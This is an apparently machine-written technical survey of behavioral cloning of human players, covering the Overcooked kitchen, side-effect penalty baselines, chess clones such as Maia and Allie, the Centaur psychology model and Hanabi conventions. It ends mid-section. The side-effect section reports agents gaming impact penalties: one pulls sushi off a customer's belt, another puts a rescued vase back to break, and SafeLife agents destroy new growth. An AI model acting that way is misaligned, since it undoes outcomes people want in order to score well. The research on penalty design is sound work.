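# Behavioral cloning of human demonstrations as a predictor of counterfactual human actions

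## Cloned human models and the counterfactual questions put to them

Behavioral cloning is a machine learning method in which engineers fit a model, called a clone, to recordings of what people did, so that it can predict a person's next action in a given situation. Some engineers want the clone to do the job itself, as when a program learns to steer from a driver's example. Others want it as a model of the person, for a machine that has to plan around people or practise with them. For this second purpose, the clone is useful only to the extent that its predictions are accurate.

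Recordings show what people did in the circumstances they encountered. The designer of a machine often needs to know what people would have done in other circumstances, for instance if the machine had taken another route through the room or had stayed switched off. People loosely call all such questions counterfactual, but the questions differ, and a clone that predicts well for one may predict badly for another.

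### The two-cook kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen drawn as a grid. The only objects are onions, dishes and soups. The cooks make a soup by putting three onions in a pot and letting them cook for 20 timesteps. They then tip the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving area, which earns both cooks 20 points. At every timestep, each cook picks one of six actions: up, down, left, right, do nothing, or "interact", which does whatever the tile in front of the cook allows, such as setting an onion down on a counter. The cooks have no reason to compete, but they can get in each other's way. In the Cramped Room layout, space is so tight that they easily collide. In another layout, Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve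 a soup alone.

Suppose one cook is a human and the other a machine. A state, written $s$, describes the whole kitchen at one timestep, including where the cooks stand, what they carry and what each pot contains. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so $\pi_H(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the human takes action $a$ in state $s$. Researchers can't observe this policy directly, so they estimate it from demonstrations, which are recordings of people acting. Carroll and colleagues had pairs of people play through a web page, then split each joint game into two recordings, one per cook. Each recording is a list of states with the action the person took there. Behavioral cloning treats the list as a classification problem with six classes, one for each action. The resulting estimate, $\hat\pi_H(a \mid s)$, gives a probability to every action in any state,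 including states no recorded player reached.

A rollout simulates a game from some starting state. At each step, the human's action is drawn from the clone and the machine's from its own policy, and the rules of the game determine the next state. Repeating this 400 times produces a complete game of the length that Carroll and colleagues scored. They used such games to train a machine partner, which on the whole did better with real people than partners trained only with other machines.

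The actions of Carroll and colleagues' clone depend only on the present state, so in the same state it responds identically to a partner who has blocked the pot ten times and one who has done it once. They point out that real players learn about each other as they play. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), a later study of the same game, allows a policy to depend on the history of play as well as the state.

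### Side effects and the people in the baseline

A simulated human becomes hard to avoid once someone asks what a machine has changed. Researchers who study side effects, the disturbance an agent causes on the way to its goal, usually subtract a penalty from the agent's reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at timestep $t$ as

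$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ rewards the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that came about, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state to compare it with, $d$ measures how far the one deviates from the other, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The simplest baseline is the initial state, $s'_t = s_0$, which requires no model of other people but fails when they are present. Krakovna and colleagues use a conveyor-belt restaurant, where a dish of sushi travels toward a hungry customer who eats it if it arrives. Once the customer has eaten, no one can restore the initial state, and the agent is penalized for the difference. This gives the agent a reason to take the sushi off the belt, and in their experiments it did. A similar failure occurs in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of test environments in which some patterns of cells change at random. The penalty made agents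 more destructive toward those patterns, because wiping out new growth brought the world closer to its initial state. In the kitchen, an agent with this baseline would be penalized whenever the other cook put an onion in the pot.

The inaction baseline cures this by comparing the present with the state that would have followed had the agent done nothing from the start. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write it with a transition function $T$, which gives the probability of each later state, and a policy that always does nothing:

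$$s'_t \sim T(s_t \mid s_0, \pi_{\text{inaction}}).$$

The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent no longer pays for it. But it may now undo its own good work. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent with a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it breaks. In the do-nothing world the vase breaks, so the agent goes on paying for the intact vase until it puts the thing back on the belt. To prevent this, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which branches off from the previous state:

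$$s'_t \sim T(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, \pi_{\text{inaction}}).$$

Now the agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise version for the same reason.

Both formulas leave room in $T$ for the agent's actions and nobody else's. The kitchen has two cooks, and its rules settle the next state only after both have acted. Write those rules as $T(s' \mid s, a^R, a^H)$, with $R$ for the machine and $H$ for the human. To turn them into a transition function with one action, someone has to supply the other:

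$$T_H(s' \mid s, a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a^R, a^H).$$

*MAT-Agent* (2025) contains the same sum for any number of agents with fixed policies. For the machine, the other players become "part of the environment", as *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* puts it, and Carroll and colleagues treated their clone this way. So wherever there are humans, a side-effect formula with a plain $T$ implicitly includes a human policy. Turner and colleagues nearly say this when they write that their baseline aims to account for other agents "implicitly present in the environment (such as humans)".

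A hypothetical example shows how much the hidden term can matter. Suppose the pot holds two onions, the human faces it holding a third, and the human's policy assigns probability 0.7 to "interact", 0.2 to doing nothing and 0.1 to stepping away. If the machine does nothing, the pot will be full at the next timestep with probability 0.7. That probability comes entirely from the human's policy, since the kitchen's rules determine only that the onion goes in if the human interacts. If a clone supplies the probability, the clone's errors carry into the baseline and then into the penalty.

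The baselines differ in how many human choices must be predicted. The initial-state baseline requires none. The inaction baseline at timestep $t$ requires $t$ in a row, each in a situation that the earlier choices helped to create. The stepwise baseline requires only one, which poses almost no problem because both cooks move at the same moment and the human cannot react to the machine's action until the next timestep. For the same reason, a single step misses most of the machine's effects on people. It also misses other delayed effects, such as a vase breaking shortly after an agent puts it on a moving belt.

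Krakovna and colleagues handle delayed harm with inaction rollouts. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, write the two branches as

$$T_\varnothing^{\tau-1}\big(T(s_t, a_t)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad T_\varnothing^{\tau}(s_t),$$

where $\varnothing$ is the do-nothing action and the exponent counts timesteps. In the left branch the agent acts once and then stops, and in the right it does nothing throughout. People carry on in both, and in the left branch they respond to what the agent did.

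"Doing nothing" can also mean different things. Krakovna and colleagues define it as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one timestep. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) instead imagine a world where the AI never came on. People who found it off would probably just try to switch it on again, they note, so the baseline also includes human reactions to the AI's absence. Lindner and colleagues point out that these two worlds can differ, since an idle machine may influence its surroundings by being there. In Cramped Room, for example, a motionless cook is an obstacle that an absent cook would not be. In Forced Coordination, the human can't serve any soup all game if their partner is idle, and how long a real person would keep trying is unknown.

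### Three questions about a blocked pot

At some timestep, the partner stands in front of the pot ($B=1$), and the other cook, who is holding an onion, waits, goes around, or puts the onion down ($Y$).

What people did when their partner blocked the pot is a question of conditional prediction, $P(Y \mid B=1)$. The answer comes from counting what the other cook did next in the recorded moments when a partner was in the way. A clone refines that count by also conditioning on the rest of the state.

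A designer programming a machine wants to know what people would do if the machine were made to block the pot. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, writes such an interventional prediction as $P(Y \mid do(B=1))$, where "do" means that someone sets $B$ from outside, regardless of what usually leads to it. This prediction can differ from one based on what people did when human partners blocked the pot, because whatever led those partners to block it may also have affected what the other cook did. Perhaps human partners stand at the pot mostly when the soup is nearly done, when the other cook has no onion to add and has already gone for a dish. If a machine stands there while the pot still needs onions, the other cook will respond differently. Pearl's own example is a shop that doubles a price. Its old sales figures include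 earlier price rises, but those happened under different market conditions, and customers may react differently to this one.

The gap can be large even in a simple environment. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, trained an artificial agent in a T-shaped maze where a reward pill was always on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. When the pill was on the left, the agent went left with probability 0.996. When the researchers placed the pill on the left themselves, regardless of the floor, that probability fell to 0.536, because the agent had been using the floor to choose its direction. A second agent, trained on every combination of floor and pill position, went left with probability 0.996 in both cases. The researchers could not have told the two agents apart by watching them in the original mazes, however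 many runs they watched.

Counterfactual prediction in the strict sense concerns an episode that has already happened. For example, a cook put her onion on the counter while her partner was blocking the pot, and the question is what she would have done had the partner not blocked it. In Pearl-style notation this is $P(Y_{B=0} \mid B=1, Y=\text{counter})$, the probability of each action with the pot clear, given what in fact happened, which is evidence about her. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) makes this exact by treating every action as a function of the situation and a noise term, which stands for whatever the situation leaves undetermined. Answering a counterfactual question means inferring the noise from the episode and keeping it while changing only the partner's action, whereas an interventional question uses a fresh draw of the noise.

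Déletang and colleagues worked through a small case of this kind. Two rooms each held a red and a green pill, one of the two gates opened at random, and an unknown agent took the red pill. They asked whether it would have taken the red pill if the other gate had opened. They assumed that the agent was equally likely to be one they had trained to prefer red or one they had trained to prefer green. The single observation raised the probability that it preferred red from 0.5 to 0.996, which gave a probability of 0.992 that it would have taken the red pill in the other room. This answer depends entirely on which agents are assumed to be possible, and human demonstrators, such as cooks, come in more than two kinds. The researchers say that without a suitable reference population no meaningful counterfactual claim is possible.

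According to *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), each of these questions requires strictly stronger assumptions or data than the one before it, so a clone's success at conditional prediction does not by itself show that it can answer the others.

The name of a side-effect baseline does not always match what its formula computes. Naiff and Goel say that comparing with a past event requires counterfactual reasoning, while comparing with a future event requires causal reasoning. By that test, the stepwise baseline with its rollouts is interventional, and the inaction baseline is counterfactual because the agent has in fact been acting all along. Yet the usual formula for the inaction baseline starts a fresh simulation at $s_0$ and uses nothing this cook has done since. It describes a cook drawn from the policy, even though the person in the room may already have shown herself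 to be unusually slow or stubborn.

Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability given that the AI stayed off, but acknowledge in a footnote that some form of counterfactual supposition might be better. The difference is smaller in their set-up because chance decides whether the AI starts, much as a coin toss decides who gets the drug in a trial. The switch-on signal passes through an unstable gas that very occasionally blocks it.

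### Two demands on a clone

For the baseline branch of a penalty, the clone must predict what people would do without the machine. Recordings of people without machines are plentiful, but they have to match the baseline in question. Carroll and colleagues recorded two people cooking together, which is neither one person alone nor one person beside an idle machine. They also discarded very poor games, those with scores roughly below what one person could manage alone (220 points in Cramped Room). This makes sense if the goal is a competent partner, but it removes the games most likely to resemble play with a partner who does nothing.

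The other branch requires predicting how people would respond to a machine action that may never have been tried. For example, the machine might start leaving onions on a counter for the human to pick up, which no recorded partner ever did. The human might understand immediately, ignore the onions, or tidy them away. The clone will still return six probabilities for that state, but no demonstration supports them.

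The value of the machine's action can depend on this second prediction. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe an AI that suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis while a clinician can override it. Suppose one suggestion led to a bad outcome and another would have avoided it. The alternative might have helped because it was a better treatment, or only because it would have led the clinician to override the AI. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how the clinician would have responded to a suggestion the AI did not make.

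A clone can meet one of these demands without meeting the other. If it was fitted to people cooking alone, it might predict very well what they do without a partner but have no basis for predicting how they would react to one. A clone fitted to games with a particular machine might predict people's reactions to that machine but be a poor guide to what they do when it is gone. A penalty with inaction rollouts measures the distance between these two predictions, so it needs both from the same clone.

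## Fitting a clone and measuring how well it predicts the next action

Engineers fit a clone by adjusting a model until it assigns high probability to the actions people took. They then test it on recordings they held back, usually by checking how well it predicts the next action. The best measurements of these predictions come from chess. People have played over a billion games on Lichess, a website that stores every position, the move the player chose and the time left on the clock. Lichess also rates each player, from roughly 500 for a beginner to 3000 for a top professional. A player rated 200 points above their opponent wins about 75% of the time.

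### From a position to a probability

The model needs the position as numbers. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) uses 18 eight-by-eight grids. Twelve mark where the pieces stand, one for each type and color, and the other six record whose turn it is and which special moves are still available. Allie, the clone in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), instead takes the list of moves so far, much as a language model takes the words so far. The position can be worked out from that list.

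A neural network then computes a score $z_a$ for every move $a$. Allie has 1,968 possible moves, each defined by a starting square and an ending square. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\hat\pi_H(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

Most of these moves are illegal in any position. Allie learned the rules from the games alone, and in tests it put only 0.2% of its probability on illegal moves.

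Suppose a player's king is in check and she has three legal moves: capture the attacking piece, block the attack, or move the king. If the network scores these moves 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The training loss, called cross-entropy or log loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the move she chose. It is 0.41 if she captured, 1.41 if she blocked and 2.41 if she moved the king.

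Say she blocked. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is that move's probability, minus 1 for the move she played, which gives 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090. Moving each score against its slope by a tenth of the slope's size raises the block's probability from 0.245 to 0.271 and lowers the loss to 1.31. In practice the training program can't set the scores directly. It changes the network's internal weights, written $\theta$, and so affects the scores in every other position too. It repeats this over a huge number of recorded moves to bring down the average loss

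$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the move someone played in position $s_i$. Because all positions share the same weights, the clone can give sensible probabilities in positions that appear nowhere in the recordings, as long as they resemble ones that do.

Beginners and masters choose differently in the same position, so the input also has to include the player's rating. Tang and colleagues sort ratings into 11 categories and let the network learn a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for each. Zhang and colleagues learn only two embeddings, one for a rating of 500 and one for 3000, and blend them for a player with rating $k$:

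$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000-k}{2500}.$$

The embedding for a 1500-rated player combines 60% of the weak embedding with 40% of the strong one. Both clones also take the opponent's rating as input, though it matters less. Changing the player's own rating changed Maia-2's predicted move in up to 22% of positions, compared with up to 6% for the opponent's rating.

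### From Maia to Maia-3

The standard score for a chess clone is move-matching accuracy, the share of recorded positions in which the clone's top-ranked move is the one the person played. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) first applied this score to ordinary chess engines, which look for the best move. Stockfish, a leading engine, matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Limiting how far ahead it searched, the usual way to weaken an engine for human opponents, did not make it better at predicting weak players' moves. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46%.

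Maia has much the same network design as Leela but learned from human chess games. It has nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million games. The best version predicted the player's move 52.9% of the time. Each version was most accurate for players rated at or slightly above the band it was trained on, so each had learned something specific to its level of play.

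Because the nine versions learned separately, their predictions could change erratically from one rating level to the next. Tang and colleagues replaced them with a single network, Maia-2. The probability it gave to the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of a sample of test positions, compared with 1% for the original Maias. Allie, by Zhang and colleagues, also predicts thinking time and resignations. Its time estimates had a correlation of 0.70 with players' real thinking times, and it resigned in 86% of the positions where people did. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, the newest of these clones, which treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input, somewhat as a language model treats words.

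Monroe and colleagues compared the clones on 884,049 positions that Zhang and colleagues had collected from 2022 Lichess games. The comparison includes GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model not designed for chess, because it can continue a written record of a game.

| Clone | Moves matched | Parameters | Training games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million | blitz, 2023–2025 |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 million | blitz, 2022 |
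| Allie without search | 55.7% | 355 million | blitz, 2022 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion | general text |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million | rapid, 2013–2023 |
| Maia (version nearest the player's rating) | 51.6% | 92 million in all | all but the fastest games |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.1 points. Search, which means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move, barely affects Allie's accuracy here.

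The models were tested on the same positions but trained on different games. The test positions all come from blitz, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game. Maia-2 was trained only on slower "rapid" games, and Lichess rates players separately in each format, so the same rating means a different strength in each. The original Maias covered ratings from 1100 to 1999, while the test games span a wider range. These differences probably explain part of the gap between the two older clones and the rest. On test games closer to its training data, Maia-2 beat Maia by almost 2 points instead of 0.4.

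The test set excludes the opening of each game, where players often follow memorized moves. Zhang and colleagues say five moves are cut and Monroe and colleagues say ten, which agree if the first count treats a move by each side as one. Moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock are also excluded because hurried moves are noisier. Scores would probably be higher with the openings included and lower with the hurried moves included. The 57.1% therefore applies to moves made after the opening with at least 30 seconds left, and a machine working with hurried people would need a separate test.

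Earlier moves improve the predictions. The rules of chess need little more than the present position to settle what can legally happen next, and Tang and colleagues left earlier positions out of Maia-2 partly for this reason, calling their effect on human decisions "anecdotally small". Monroe and colleagues measured it with a small version of Maia-3. Accuracy was 54.0% with the present position alone and 55.4% with the previous seven added, while going back 31 positions brought no further gain. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had earlier found a gain of about 3 points from giving Maia the previous 12 turns. (Monroe and colleagues list Maia as having no history, which conflicts with the original description.)

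The gain was largest for weak players. Monroe and colleagues suggest that recent moves carry information about who is playing, which makes the next move easier to predict. If so, recent actions should also help predict the next one in the two-cook kitchen, where Carroll and colleagues' clone takes only the present state as input.

### What 57% means

A score of 57.1% does not mean that Maia-3 is wrong about people in the other 42.9% of positions. Return to the king in check, and suppose that of all players with this rating, 50% would capture, 30% would block and 20% would step aside. No clone can match more than half of their moves, because it has to name one move for all of them. Even a clone that had these percentages exactly right would score 50% here. In general, the highest accuracy possible for a given set of inputs is the average, over test positions, of the probability of the most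 popular move:

$$\text{ceiling} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a \pi_H(a \mid s)\Big].$$

Nobody knows this number for chess. Measuring it directly would require moves by many people in the same position, but as Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) points out, the vast majority of positions in real games occur only once. The positions that recur most are in the opening, which the test set excludes. The same person may also choose differently if the same position comes up again.

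The ceiling on accuracy also depends on what information the clone has. According to Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess*, versions of Maia trained further on one player's games predicted that player's moves with up to 65% accuracy, compared with around 50% for the general version. Some of what looks like randomness across a rating band is therefore stable differences between players. However, the method needed thousands of games from the player.

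Monroe and colleagues argue that clones are already close to the highest accuracy possible for weaker players. Accuracy for these players levels off at around 50%, and making Maia-3 larger helps much less than it does for strong players. They attribute this to weak play being simple to model but inconsistent, whereas strong play is consistent but hard to work out. This is plausible but still a conjecture, since accuracy could also level off because all the models lack some information, such as the player's identity.

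The average also mixes easy and hard predictions. When one move is far better than the rest, such as recapturing a piece, it is often obvious, and every model does well. Allie matched 87% of pawn promotions. Mistakes are harder to predict, but Maia still predicted the exact move for over 25% of gross blunders, such as leaving the queen where the opponent could take it for free.

### Accuracy, log loss and calibration

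Accuracy depends only on the clone's top-ranked move, so it doesn't measure how the clone spreads its probability. Here are four hypothetical clones for the king in check, where people capture 50% of the time, block 30% and step aside 20%.

| Clone | Capture | Block | Step aside | Moves matched | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 50% | 1.03 |
| Partly trained | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 50% | 1.11 |
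| Overconfident | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | 2.31 |
| Nearly even | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 30% | 1.06 |

The first three clones have the same accuracy, although the overconfident one is badly wrong about half the players. The last clone matches far fewer moves because it gives the block a slightly higher probability than the capture, but its probabilities are closer to the real ones than the partly trained clone's are. Log loss ranks all four sensibly because its average is lowest when a clone's probabilities equal the real ones.

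This difference matters more than the accuracy score for a side-effect baseline, which weights each possible human action by its probability. If a cook puts the onion in the pot with probability 0.7, a clone that gives 0.95 will match as many moves as one that gives 0.7, but it will overstate how often the pot would fill if the machine did nothing.

Researchers often report log loss as perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the clone is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four moves. The small version of Maia-3 whose first choice matched 55.4% of moves had a log loss of 1.387, or a perplexity of almost exactly 4, so it typically gave the move people played a probability of only about a quarter.

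Accuracy and perplexity can also rank clones differently. Among the original Maia models in Tang and colleagues' tests, the one for players rated around 1500 had the highest average accuracy, but the one for players rated around 1900 had the lowest perplexity, at 4.67 compared with 5.26. The accuracy and perplexity figures come from different sets of positions, so the comparison isn't exact. Maia-2 lowered perplexity to 4.07, and Tang and colleagues note that perplexity may improve more than the gains in accuracy suggest.

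The lowest log loss a clone can reach is also unknown. Even the exact clone has a loss of 1.03 in the example, because people vary. A researcher who measures 1.387 can't tell how much of that comes from this variation and how much from errors in the clone.

Calibration can be checked without knowing that limit. A clone is calibrated if people play the moves it gives a probability of 0.3 about 30% of the time, and similarly for other probabilities. But a calibrated clone can still be uninformative. Suppose beginners castle in some position 20% of the time and experts 80%, and the test has equal numbers of each. A clone that ignores ratings and always says 50% is perfectly calibrated over the whole test and wrong about everyone in it. Calibration is therefore most useful when researchers check it separately for the groups or situations they care about. (Zhang and colleagues use "skill calibration"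 for something else, namely whether Allie is an even match for opponents of every rating.)

### How Maia-2 simulates a weaker player

A clone can give good probabilities without reaching them the way people do. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined what changes inside Maia-2 when its rating input is lowered. They collected over a million positions in which it predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. A low rating might make the network stop representing important facts about the board, such as a threat to a piece, or the network might still represent these facts but use them less when choosing a move.

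To tell these apart, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to detect 172 chess concepts from the network's internal activity. The probes were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. The researchers then retrained only the network's output layer, which turns that activity into move scores, separately for each of 71 concepts. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the layer only on activity from the highest rating setting, the share in the lowest band still reached 80.0%. On average, a layer trained for one concept did not improve play in positions about another and often made it worse, so the retraining had not simply produced a stronger player.

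This is good evidence that Maia-2 keeps information about a threat even when it predicts that a beginner will miss it. The result is somewhat less surprising because positions were included only if Maia-2 found the best move at the top rating. The 172 concepts also describe the current board and leave out plans several moves long. Tang and colleagues had found that a broader quantity, Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position, did become easier to read from Maia-2's activity as the rating rose. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that repairing the moves at the output layer does not show that the network normally produces weak moves there.

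A real beginner who blunders may not have seen the threat. On an ordinary board, this doesn't affect how good the prediction is. It could matter if someone pointed out the threat, because what the player did next would then depend on why they had blundered. Jiao and colleagues similarly conclude that human-like mistakes don't establish that a simulated student models what a real student knows.

### Centaur and its critics

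Few tasks with fixed rules have been recorded as often as chess. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried the same approach across psychology in *Centaur*. They wrote out 160 experiments as plain text, with 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 participants, and called the collection Psych-101. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on these transcripts. They again used cross-entropy loss, but only on the words that recorded a participant's response, so Centaur learned to predict the choices and not the instructions.

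The test data came from the 10% of participants in each experiment who were left out of training. Centaur's average log loss on their choices was 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64% on the response the person gave. The loss was 0.58 (about 56%) for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 (about 57%) for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur beat these specialized models in all but one experiment.

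Predicting the choices of new participants in familiar experiments is a fairly easy test, so Binz and colleagues also tried tasks that differed increasingly from the training data. Psych-101 includes a decision task in which spaceships travel to planets in search of treasure. On a version of this task with magic carpets, Centaur's loss was 0.51, against 0.61 for the specialized model. They next tried a game with three slot-machine-like options. Psych-101 had games of this kind with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. Centaur's loss was 0.42, while the specialized model's was 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 it would get by giving each option equal probability.

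The last test was on logical reasoning, which had been deliberately kept out of Psych-101, and used questions based on the American law school admission test. Centaur's loss was 1.65 and Llama's was 1.92. Questions on the real test have five possible answers. If those in the experiment did too, a model that gave each answer a probability of one fifth would have had a loss of 1.61, slightly better than Centaur's. The extra training helped, but on this measure Centaur still did not predict well how people reason about such questions.

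Pirolli and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, dispute Binz and colleagues' claim that Centaur is a step toward a unified theory of cognition. They argue that it leads toward a unified model of behavior "sans cognition", and add that the published version of the Centaur paper toned down an earlier claim to have produced the first true unified model. The objection concerns explanation, so someone who only wants predictions could accept it and still use Centaur. But it matters for prediction in unfamiliar situations, where a model of how people think might still apply when patterns in past choices no longer hold.

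*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) concludes that judging a fine-tuned language model in such experiments requires a careful examination of the training dataset. How impressive the magic-carpet result is depends on how much the model could learn from the spaceship version, and the same is true of the three-option game and what the model could learn from similar games in Psych-101. Llama's original training text may also contain published accounts of some of the experiments.

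### Testing on positions that people reached

In all the accuracy and log-loss tests above, the researchers scored the clone's predictions one choice at a time, always from a recorded situation. If the clone predicted the wrong move, the next test position was still the one the human players reached. In a rollout, a clone's mistakes change the situations it faces next, but in these tests they affect only the score. Binz and colleagues also fed Centaur's own answers back to it in three tasks, which they consider a much stronger test, and its overall patterns of behavior resembled people's. However, those tasks were close to ones in its training data.

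The chess positions are also familiar because humans made the moves on both sides. Lichess tries to remove cheats who copy moves from an engine, which helps keep engine moves out of the recordings but also removes cases where people were responding to them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Allie on chess positions from games of random legal moves, which are unlike those in human games. Its top move was legal 99.9% of the time, or 96.6% when the king was in check. They could score only legality because no person had chosen the moves in those games.

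## How much human data a clone needs and what it loses without it

Lichess has so many games that Monroe and colleagues could resample them to give every skill level equal weight when training Maia-3. A clone trained on fewer recordings usually predicts worse overall, but its accuracy falls more for some behavior than for others. It may predict common behavior well and rare behavior very badly.

### Sixteen games or a hundred thousand

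The two-cook kitchen study has one of the smaller datasets. Carroll and colleagues recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and kept 12 to 17 joint games for each kitchen layout. They split these between two clones, one for the machine to practise with and one to test it against, so each clone learned from about eight games by at most 16 people. Those games contain roughly 18,000 recorded steps, but many are nearly identical, such as those of a cook walking across the room.

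Hanabi, a cooperative card game, lies between the kitchen and chess. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, collected 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live, a website where people play it online. They released 1,858 of them and kept the rest private. (The stand-in human players in their benchmark draw on 147,621 games in all, including three-player ones.)

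| Clone | Games | Recorded actions, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, one layout | 8 | 18,000 |
| Hanabi, released two-player games | 1,858 | 120,000 |
| Hanabi, all two-player games | 101,096 | 6.6 million |
| Chess, one version of the original Maia | 12 million | several hundred million |

The last three action counts are estimates from typical game lengths.

Clones of Hanabi players predict human actions better when trained on more data. A clone trained only on the released two-player games had a log loss of 0.86 on held-out human actions, compared with about 0.48 for clones trained on the full collection, which is about 50 times as large. Dizdarević and colleagues tuned the two kinds of clone differently, so the amount of data may not explain the whole gap.

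### Features made by hand

With so few games, Carroll and colleagues gave their clones only 64 hand-chosen numbers as input. These give the position, relative to the cook, of the other player and of the nearest onion, dish, soup, dispenser, serving area and pot in each state (empty, part full, cooking or ready). They also give the cook's own position and direction, and whether there is an empty counter alongside. The machine partner in the same study, which could play as many simulated games as it needed, received 20 grids that together described everything in the room.

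Giving the network positions relative to the cook helps because a grid looks different every time the same situation occurs in a new place. Suppose a cook has an onion two steps to the left. With a grid as input, the network would need examples from many parts of the room to learn that the cook usually goes left. When the input lists the nearest onion as two steps left, what the clone learns from examples in one corner also applies in the others.

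The drawback is that the researchers have to decide in advance what information the clone might need. The only onion the 64 numbers describe is the nearest one, so a single onion on a counter and a row of five can produce the same input. A person might notice that their partner was building up a stock and stop fetching onions. This clone could not learn to predict that, however many recordings it had, because its input doesn't show how many onions are on the counter.

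How well a clone does with a given amount of data also depends on the task. In three of the five layouts, most clones paired with themselves scored about as well as an average person. They did much worse in Forced Coordination and in Counter Circuit, where the efficient strategy is to pass onions over a counter instead of carrying them around it. These two layouts had 12 and 15 games and the others had 16 or 17, but that difference is probably too small to explain the lower scores. The strategies were probably harder to learn from a few examples, although the score for a whole game also reflects mistakes that build on one another.

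### Hanabi and the convention gap

Researchers can't tell from scores and average losses which behavior a clone has failed to learn. This is easier to find out in Hanabi, because they can calculate how risky each move looked to the player who made it.

The deck has cards in five colors, numbered 1 to 5, and the players build one stack per color in ascending order. Each player sees their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a color or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit on any stack, the pair loses one of three lives, and losing the third ends the game.

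Literally, a color hint gives only the color. Among experienced players it often also means "play this card". A regularity of this kind, which gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect, is called a convention. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure how much better people do than the literal content of the hints would allow. For each card played, they calculate the probability $\hat p_i$ that it would fail, given only the hints and the cards in view. They then compare the average with what happened:

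$$\text{convention gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded.

In a worked example, hints have established that a card is red or blue and numbered from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 will fit. The player can see some copies elsewhere, which leaves eight cards that could be the one in hand. One is a red 2 and two are blue 4s, so the literal probability of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If people played many such cards and only 10% failed, the gap between the literal probability and the actual failure rate would be 52.5 percentage points.

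In 425 games between people on hanab.live, the gap was 26.2 points. The cards people played failed 5.3% of the time, while the card with the lowest literal risk would have failed 15.6% of the time, so people were not just choosing the card that looked safest.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap goes to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what was said and seen, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. So if a gap remains when the shuffle is fair and the players are honest, the partner's choices convey something more. This could be an agreed convention or just the partner's tendency to point out playable cards.

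### A clone of people and a clone of a machine

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, used this measure to test what a clone keeps. They trained one clone on 1,700 of the human games that Dizdarević and colleagues released and, as a control, another on games that an AI agent played with itself. The agent is the fifth level in a series. The first level learns to read hints only literally, and each later level can read more into them. Both clones had the same network design, amount of data and number of training steps.

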